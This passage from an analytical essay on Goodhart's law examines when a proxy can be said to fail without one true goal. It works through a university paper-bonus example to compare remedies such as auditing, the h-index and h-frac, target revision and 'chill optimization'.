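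Artificial sweeteners are another example. The taste of sugar originally guided animals to food with plenty of energy. Aspartame triggers the same receptors far more strongly than sugar does, so sweetness no longer indicates energy. Taste has failed as a way of finding calories, but that failure is useful to people who buy aspartame because they want sweetness without the calories.

John and colleagues therefore say that nobody can identify a proxy failure without specifying a goal at a particular level. Pernu (2024) goes a little further in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, arguing that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on an observer's wider view of the system.

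A failure can be relative to a goal and still be a fact. A knife can be too blunt for surgery and sharp enough to butter toast, and both judgements are definite. The evolutionary cases show that the word "failure" is incomplete until someone says whose goal is meant. Nobody set the opossum's race for anyone's sake, but with a hospital target the answer is usually obvious, because the government set the target for the sake of patients and said so.

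John and colleagues come closest to the no-true-goal thesis when they discuss companies. Managers who want profit tell the sales department to raise revenue, and the department tells its staff to make more telephone calls. Revenue is the managers' proxy for profit, but it is the department's goal. Braganza added in the interview that profit is itself only a proxy, which standard economic theory takes to measure welfare. The article concludes that goals are "abstract objects" that help explain why proxies are as they are, and that proxies are the only physical traces goals leave. But a goal can still explain other things, even if it leaves no other trace. If the sales staff keep their calls short to make more of them, the company's interest in revenue explains why the head of sales is annoyed.

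Inferring the goal directly from behaviour would avoid these questions, but it would also rule out by assumption any failure of the proxy. John and colleagues raise this objection to an argument by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that because addicts take drugs, drug-taking by definition reflects their preferences. On that definition, an addict's reward system cannot fail the addict, whatever it leads to. The same reasoning would count the drilled class as a success, by assuming that a high score was what the school wanted all along.

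The animal cases also show that the measurement half of Long's account can apply without the half about a well-defined goal. Some female fish choose males by their red colouring, which comes from pigments that seem to indicate good health. Some males have evolved the ability to make other red pigments that may be easier to produce, and the females cannot always tell the difference. This is clearly a measurement problem, even though no fish has a well-defined goal in mind.

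### How much of a goal the law needs

nostalgebraist complained that people who explain Goodhart's law have to assume a function whose maximum is the one true target. Neth makes it possible to check how much of that assumption is necessary. He starts with a true utility function, and then asks how far one can alter it before his conditions for proxy failure stop holding. The more alteration a condition survives, the less it assumes about the goal.

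Compactness, the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use, still holds if one multiplies every value by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It can fail under other changes, even ones that preserve the order of the states. Someone who relies on Compactness must therefore believe there are facts about how much better one state is than another, not only about which is better.

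Neth's Actual Balance, which compares the present with life without some omitted feature, requires only that states be ranked from worse to better. For the person who starts with 3 units each of happiness (x) and beauty (y), maximising happiness alone lowers x + y from 6 to 4.25. If the true value is the cube of x + y, it falls from 216 to about 77. The states are in the same order on both scales, so the move is a loss on either one.

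How serious the loss is depends on the scale. The best state within the budget, (3.32, 3.32), has a value of 6.64 on the first scale and 293 on the second. On the first scale, maximising happiness loses 2.7 times as much as the person could have gained by going to the best state, compared with 1.8 times as much on the second. Someone who believes only in the order of the states can say that the proxy failed, but not which figure is right.

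The order can be incomplete, because the states without the omitted feature need not be comparable with each other. A university department can apply Actual Balance without knowing whether 40 trivial papers would be better than 60. It only needs to know that its present research is better than either. If it could not compare its present research with 60 trivial papers, Actual Balance would not hold.

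Minimal Balance requires even less, only that the best feasible states all contain some of an omitted feature. It therefore still holds after any change to the ranking that keeps the same states at the top, even if it reorders all the others. Neth regards the existence of a set of best states as a modest assumption.

The assumption is mathematically modest, but people often find it harder to identify the best state than to compare two ordinary ones. Still, Minimal Balance doesn't require a full description of the best state. A parent only needs to be confident that an ideal education would include some curiosity. A school that maximised test scores until no curiosity was left would then have missed the ideal. But the parent could not conclude from this alone that the school had become worse, since it may have been far from ideal to begin with.

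### Several admissible goals

We can represent an indefinite goal as an order with gaps. We can also list the admissible goals, which are all the definite goals that would be reasonable versions of what someone wants, and see whether they agree. Suppose someone cares about both happiness and beauty but has no settled view of how to weigh them. The table gives the value of four states in Neth's example under four possible weightings.

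| Possible goal | Start, (3, 3) | Even split, (3.32, 3.32) | Mostly happiness, (4, 2) | Happiness alone, (4.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6 | 6.64 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2x + y | 9 | 9.97 | 10 | 8.50 |
| x + 2y | 9 | 9.97 | 8 | 4.25 |
| 3x + y | 12 | 13.29 | 14 | 12.74 |

If the only admissible goals are x + y, 2x + y and x + 2y, then maximising happiness alone makes things worse by all of them. The proxy has definitely failed, even though there is no one true goal. If 3x + y is also admissible, the person gains 0.74 by that goal, so whether things got better depends on the goal. There may then be no answer to whether the proxy failed, and thinking more about the numbers will not produce one.

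The disagreement depends on how many units of beauty a unit of happiness is worth. If that number is a, the move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is a loss when a is below about 2.4 and a gain when it is above. Someone who is unsure whether happiness matters half as much as beauty or twice as much can still be certain that the move is a failure, but not someone who is unsure whether it matters twice as much or three times as much, because the threshold lies between those two values.

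Whether a change is clearly an improvement under an indefinite goal also depends on where the person starts. Suppose the admissible goals are again x + y, 2x + y and x + 2y, but the person starts at (2, 2). Ending at (4.25, 0) raises x + y from 4 to 4.25 and 2x + y from 6 to 8.5, but lowers x + 2y from 6 to 4.25. The indefinite goal therefore doesn't settle whether this change is an improvement, though it gave a clear answer from the other starting point.

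Whether partial optimisation fails can also be indeterminate, even where full optimisation clearly does. Moving from (3, 3) to (4, 2) leaves x + y unchanged, raises 2x + y and lowers x + 2y. The result is worse by all three goals only as beauty approaches zero. This may be why people argue for so long about whether a target has begun to do harm and then agree quite suddenly that it has gone too far.

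An outcome can also be a success under every admissible goal. Someone who maximised x + y would reach the even split, which is better than the start under all four weightings in the table. The person in this example has no single utility function, but maximising a fixed formula still works because the formula includes both features and weights them in a way that isn't disastrous under any admissible goal. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, write that without a valid expected-utility framework, any approach based purely on maximisation "is ultimately bound to fail".

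Some judgements hold over a much wider range of goals than others. Under this budget, the best state includes some beauty as long as a unit of happiness is worth less than 19 units of beauty. People who disagree about whether maximising happiness is worse than doing nothing can therefore still agree that it is not the best option. Actual Balance and Minimal Balance answer these two questions.

nostalgebraist could reply that a list of admissible goals is one more standard, with Goodhart problems of its own. Somebody has to decide which goals belong on the list, and might leave out one that matters. This is a good objection when the verdict depends on a doubtful case. If the person is unsure whether 3x + y is a reasonable version of what they want, they should be equally unsure whether the proxy failed. But if the greatest weight anyone seriously proposes for happiness is 2, it doesn't matter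 whether the exact limit is 1.9 or 2.1, because the verdict would change only at 2.4. Nobody can name the minute at which evening becomes night, but it is certainly dark at midnight.

Many of the real failures are clear in this way. Reasonable people could weigh prompt first appointments against prompt follow-ups very differently and still agree that meeting a target did not justify English eye patients losing their sight. The University of Rochester's business school, which gained in teaching and lost in research, may be an indeterminate case. One professor might give up three articles for a noticeably better course, while another might not give up even one. If both views of the school's purpose are reasonable, there may be no fact about whether it gained overall.

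## What each reading recommends

Suppose a university department pays each of its 20 researchers £1,000 for every paper that carries their name. Over three years, their claims rise from 40 a year to 80. The head of department looks into the extra 40 claims. Ten come from colleagues who added each other's names to papers they had not worked on. Another 20 come from people who split one study into several thin papers. The last ten are for research that nobody would have done without the bonus.

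Meanwhile, under pressure to publish, researchers spend less time checking their results, and few share their data. Manheim explains that people who keep a dataset private can get more papers out of it.

The head wants to keep the ten new pieces of research and get rid of the rest. If she holds the measurability reading, she will try to improve how she counts research. If she holds the mismatch reading, she will weaken the incentives or keep changing what she pays for. If she doubts that the department has a true goal, she will want her colleagues to agree on what they want before she pays for anything.

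### Better records and more indicators

An easy improvement is to have someone other than the researchers keep the record. The university library could list the papers and ask each author to state what they contributed. Auditors would then have to make false claims unprofitable. If they check one claim in ten, a fine has to exceed £9,000 to deter someone from making a false claim for £1,000, because the claimant gets away with it nine times out of ten. If they check half the claims, a fine of just over £1,000 is enough, but the auditors have five times as much work.

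Auditing deals with the ten added names. It does nothing about the data that nobody shares or about the 20 thin papers, which are genuine and which the library would record correctly.

Manheim describes several ways to make a measure harder to exploit. Applied to the department, they look like this.

| Option | What it helps with | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification: pay for shared datasets as well as papers | Neglect of data | Splitting, since people can split datasets too | Somebody has to weigh and police each new item |
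| Secrecy: do not announce what earns the bonus | Gaming of a known rule | Neglect of anything staff do not realise the department wants | Seems unfair, and stops working once people see who got paid |
| Choosing afterwards: list possible measures in advance, then pick from them after the year's work | Gaming that the head can recognise | Gaming that she cannot recognise | Late feedback, and room for favouritism |
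| Randomisation: draw the weights by lot | Exploiting one measure to the full | Neglect of anything not in the draw | Luck affects pay |
| Human judgement: have colleagues rate the work | Thin papers | Flattery of the raters | Reading time, and rivalry if one person's gain is another's loss |

Manheim thinks diversifying measures can help, even if the added ones are crude, because a target gives zero weight to anything it omits. But extra measures add little if the same trick defeats them all. His example is a school that tests more subjects when its pupils are cheating on the tests.

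Randomising the weights changes incentives less than one might expect. Suppose the head will toss a coin in December to decide whether papers or datasets earn £1,000 each. A researcher who doesn't mind risk will value each paper and each dataset at £500, as if the head had announced that rate for both.

Randomisation is more useful when it reduces the amount of measuring. If a panel needs three hours to judge a paper, judging all 80 takes 240 hours. It could instead read one paper by each of the 20 researchers, chosen by lot, and multiply its score by the number of papers that person published. This takes 60 hours. A researcher might be able to publish a study as one paper worth 9 points or as three thin papers worth 2 points each. The panel's method gives 9 points for the single paper and 6 for the three, whereas the old bonus paid three times as much for splitting. However, the score of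 someone with one excellent paper and one poor one depends on the draw. The head has replaced some distortion with noise, which she can reduce by having the panel read more papers.

The panel must be able to recognise good work. Harzing (2024), in *The individual annualised h-index*, argues that nothing can replace careful evaluation by experts in the field, but concedes that time and expertise are not always available. A department without them may turn to citations.

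### The h-index and a proposed replacement

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. A scientist with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each, but not eleven with at least eleven. The index should therefore be harder to raise with thin papers than a simple count of papers. Manheim uses it as an example of a badly chosen metric, partly because Hirsch recommended it for being easy to compute from an existing database. Universities and funders now use it widely. In Italy, according to *The increasing authorship trend in neuroscience* (2024), it counts towards the national qualification required for academic promotion.

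In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tested how well the h-index matches scientists' standing among their peers. They took 1,000 highly cited researchers from each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. They collected 1.3 million articles with 102 million citations from the Scopus database, and repeated the work with a larger set from Google Scholar. They used prizes, academy memberships and similar honours as evidence of reputation. About a quarter of the scientists had received such honours.

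In the Scopus data for physics, the correlation between the ranking by h-index and the ranking by awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Averaged over all fields and both databases, the correlation fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. When a consortium of a thousand people publishes a hundred papers, every member's h-index can rise. But these consortia were not the main cause, because the decline remained after Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors.

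The recommended replacement for the h-index, *h-frac*, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. Its average correlation with awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. It also predicted awards five years ahead better than the h-index did.

In the department, h-frac would fix the inflation that comes from sharing authorship, but not the inflation that comes from splitting papers. Suppose two colleagues have each written ten papers alone, with 20 citations each, so both have an h-index of 10. If they put both names on all 20 papers, each has an h-index of 20 without doing any more research. Their h-frac stays at 10, because each gets credit for only ten citations per paper. But if one of them had instead split every paper in two, and everyone who cited the original had cited both halves, that person's h-index and h-frac would both have risen from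 10 to 20.

Later tests give h-frac modest support. Singhal and Karlapalem (2023), in *Analysis of h-index for research awards*, looked at where 65 award winners ranked among highly cited researchers in biology, computer science and economics. H-frac put 22 of them in the top 5 per cent of their field, compared with 17 for the h-index. Within the top 20 per cent, the two were almost level, at 48 and 47. Singhal and Karlapalem's own index put 32 in the top 5 per cent. Like h-frac, it divides by the number of authors, but it also takes into account how many citations the citing papers received.

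In *Combining citation and productivity metrics through harmonic mean enhances researcher ranking accuracy*, Mustafa, Khattak and colleagues (2025) compared 64 indices on 1,060 neuroscientists, half of them award winners. They recommended an index that combines two others. They note that earlier comparisons found no index that was consistently best across datasets.

All these studies use awards as the standard, but awards are also a proxy. A Nobel prize in physics can go to at most three people, so awards may not reflect what large teams achieve. H-frac might match awards partly because both give little credit to members of large teams.

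The studies also can't show how h-frac would perform as a target, because hardly anyone has used it as one. *What Is Wrong With the Current Evaluative Bibliometrics?* (2022) reports that popular providers of citation data still show only the uncorrected h-index. Koltun and Hafner found no sign that h-frac penalises collaboration unreasonably, and several of the highest-scoring physicists worked in teams of four to six. But nobody was paying those physicists for their h-frac. If the department paid researchers for theirs, a researcher whose student had done half the work on a paper with 20 citations could double her credit by leaving the student's name off.

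### Pushing less hard, or changing the target

On the mismatch reading, even a better index will leave something out, so the head should also limit how hard people pursue it. She could pay £2,000 to everyone who publishes at least two papers a year, with nothing extra for further papers. A researcher who has already published two would have no reason to split a third. But a researcher with only one good paper would gain £2,000 by splitting it, compared with £1,000 before.

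Manheim gives a real example of how a limit can backfire. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to get their crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may now work more than before. A threshold also gives productive people no reason to do more, so the department may lose some of its ten new pieces of research. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule similarly forgoes gains to avoid losses.

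Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the target as people respond to it. Their method uses a feature's *sensitivity*, which is how much value would be added by spending a little more of the budget on that feature. Suppose a researcher divides 29 hours a week between writing, checking results and preparing data for others to use, and the value of the work is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each. Each extra hour on an activity then adds less value than the last, so the activity with the fewest hours has the highest sensitivity.

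| What the head does | Writing | Checking | Data | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 | 9 | 4 | 9.00 |
| Rewards data, and stops in time | 16 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.10 |
| Rewards data, and stops late | 16 | 4 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Rewards data, and never stops | 0 | 0 | 29 | 5.39 |
| Rewards writing and data together, with checking held constant | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.32 |

If the head rewards work on data, and researchers take the time from checking, the value rises until they have moved two and a half hours, then falls back to where it started by the time they have moved five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can therefore guarantee improvement only if people respond slowly compared with how often the head revises the target. They also assume that nobody wastes resources, so every hour taken from checking goes into data. Without that assumption, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to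 stop at once.

A more ambitious version combines the most and least neglected activities in one target, weighted correctly, and keeps everything else constant. In the example, one round brings the value to 9.32 out of a possible 9.33. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated rounds lead to the best state under their conditions.

Neth objects that the head used a proxy because she lacked the measurements this requires. The head would have to know how much time goes into each activity and what another hour of it is worth. She would also have to keep people from cutting back on checking, which she may be unable to observe. Neth also considers Compactness, which the proof relies on, too strong.

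The objection is very strong against the promise of reaching the best state, but weaker against a head who only wants some improvement. She can choose what to reward next without knowing the exact value of an hour. She needs to know only which activity is most neglected, and she may learn that by talking to her staff. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. But a changing target creates its own problem in research, where a project can take years. People who expect the rules to change may avoid starting projects that would outlast the current rules.

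### Stopping when things get worse

Neth describes a less demanding strategy that he calls "chill optimization". The head sets the best target she can devise and withdraws it as soon as the department's research starts to get worse. She then looks for a better target and tries again. She doesn't need to measure every feature of the research, only to know whether it is getting better or worse overall. The strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement, because a target can do harm from the start, but it should limit the damage.

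The damage may be hard to notice in time. Suppose the true value of the department's research is 10 when the bonus begins, rises to 11 and then 12 over the next two years, then falls by 1 a year. If the head could see each change at once, she would stop the bonus when the value fell to 11. If it takes three years to tell how good a piece of research is, she will learn of that first fall when the value is 8, lower than when the bonus began.

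She may also stop too soon. If research improves by half a point a year, but each year's assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the assessed quality will still fall in about 36 per cent of years. Waiting for several bad years in a row would prevent most false alarms but would lengthen the delay.

Neth adds that even a real fall may have another cause. A cut in funding could make research worse while the bonus is making it better. The head could guard against this by choosing half of the research groups at random and paying the bonus only to them. A cut that affected both halves would not mislead her. With only a few groups, though, she would detect only a large effect.

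She still needs to judge quality to compare the two halves. Outside readers could score a few papers from each half without knowing which groups received the bonus. The scores are informative only while nobody's pay depends on them, since otherwise they become a second target. Chill optimization still needs measurement, but the department need not score every researcher, and an occasional rough comparison may be enough.

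Manheim similarly recommends using many measures for feedback rather than for rewards. The head could use the publication count to find people who are struggling and pair them with colleagues who are doing well.

Finally, she may notice the harm but be unable to act on it. Neth mentions possible legal or institutional reasons to carry on, such as a bonus that the university has written into people's contracts.

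### Settling the aim first

All these remedies assume that the head can recognise worse research, but her colleagues may disagree with her. Suppose some of them want discoveries, others want well-trained doctoral students, and others want work that the local hospital can use. Someone who accepts the no-true-goal thesis will not expect better data to show which group is right. The colleagues will have to negotiate, and on this view they create a goal by agreeing on it.

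Manheim recommends structured discussions when goals conflict or are unclear, with the aim of finding something everyone can accept, even if it is nobody's ideal. He thinks a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric. But these discussions take too much time and analysis for many small problems, and no compromise can fully achieve conflicting goals.

If whatever the colleagues agree on is only another proxy, they should limit how far and how long they pursue it. They could make one small change at a time, such as paying for shared datasets for a year, and set a date to review it. Someone who believes there is a true goal but doesn't know what it is has reason to do much the same.

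This approach keeps the department from committing heavily to an aim that its members will come to regret. It does not address false claims. It can also stall, because anyone who does well under the current rules can refuse to agree to new ones. Small steps may miss improvements that require a temporary loss, such as a new laboratory that produces nothing for two years. Without a fixed objective, staff also have a harder time holding the head accountable. Manheim warns that managers who can choose which metrics to apply may use them to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

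### Leaving the method to the department

Dan Davies thinks that someone worrying about Goodhart's law is probably managing too closely. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he recommends what the management theorist Stafford Beer called a resource bargain. A manager and a unit agree on what the unit will produce and what resources it will get, and the unit decides how to do the work. The university might give the department five years of funding in return for good research, and stop counting its papers.

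This would remove the reason to split studies and let researchers decide whether an hour is better spent on writing, checking or data. But the university still has to judge what it gets in return. That is harder than judging a vaccination campaign by the number of cases of disease, because the value of good research may not be clear for decades. One reader similarly argued that it is impossible to test what people really want schools to accomplish. The university could ask outside experts to assess the department every five years, but if much of the department's funding depended on their verdict, it would start working to please them.

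The bargain also requires trust, and Davies admits that hardly any managers can hand their problems to a completely trustworthy unit. For the rest, he endorses advice from a summary that the AI model Claude produced for the writer Jenn Pahlka. The advice is to use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and investigate surprising figures rather than reward or penalize people for them. The head would have discovered the splitting early if she had read a few papers by anyone whose output suddenly doubled.

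Another reader thought that trust can help a lot in small groups if everyone knows that gaming a measure is a much worse offence than missing a target. But they warned that high-trust organisations can suffer more blatant fraud.

### Choosing a remedy for the department

The head can choose among these remedies by asking five questions in order.

1. **Do the people involved agree on which results would be worse?** Her colleagues disagree about discoveries, students and the hospital, but they all think the 20 thin papers are a waste. She can act on the splitting now. She should not set permanent rates for papers and datasets until they have discussed how much each is worth.

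2. **Would the problem remain if every record were true?** The ten claims from added names would disappear, so the library should keep the list and auditors should check it. The thin papers and the neglected data would remain.

3. **Can anyone measure what the target leaves out, and say what it is worth?** A panel can recognise a thin paper by reading it, so it should read a sample. The department can count shared datasets, but it doesn't yet know what to pay for them. Nobody can easily see how carefully researchers check their results.

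4. **How much is there to lose?** If the department had been producing almost nothing, even a crude bonus might have been worth the side effects. But it was already publishing 40 papers a year, and if most of them were sound, less careful checking could do a lot of damage.

5. **Would anyone find out in time?** Mistakes in published research may take years to come to light. The head could find some of them sooner by paying outsiders to repeat the analysis in a few papers each year, chosen by lot. If the university will pay for that, she can keep a small bonus and withdraw it when errors become more common. If it won't, she should stop paying for papers and rely on salaries, even though the department will probably lose most of the ten new pieces of research.
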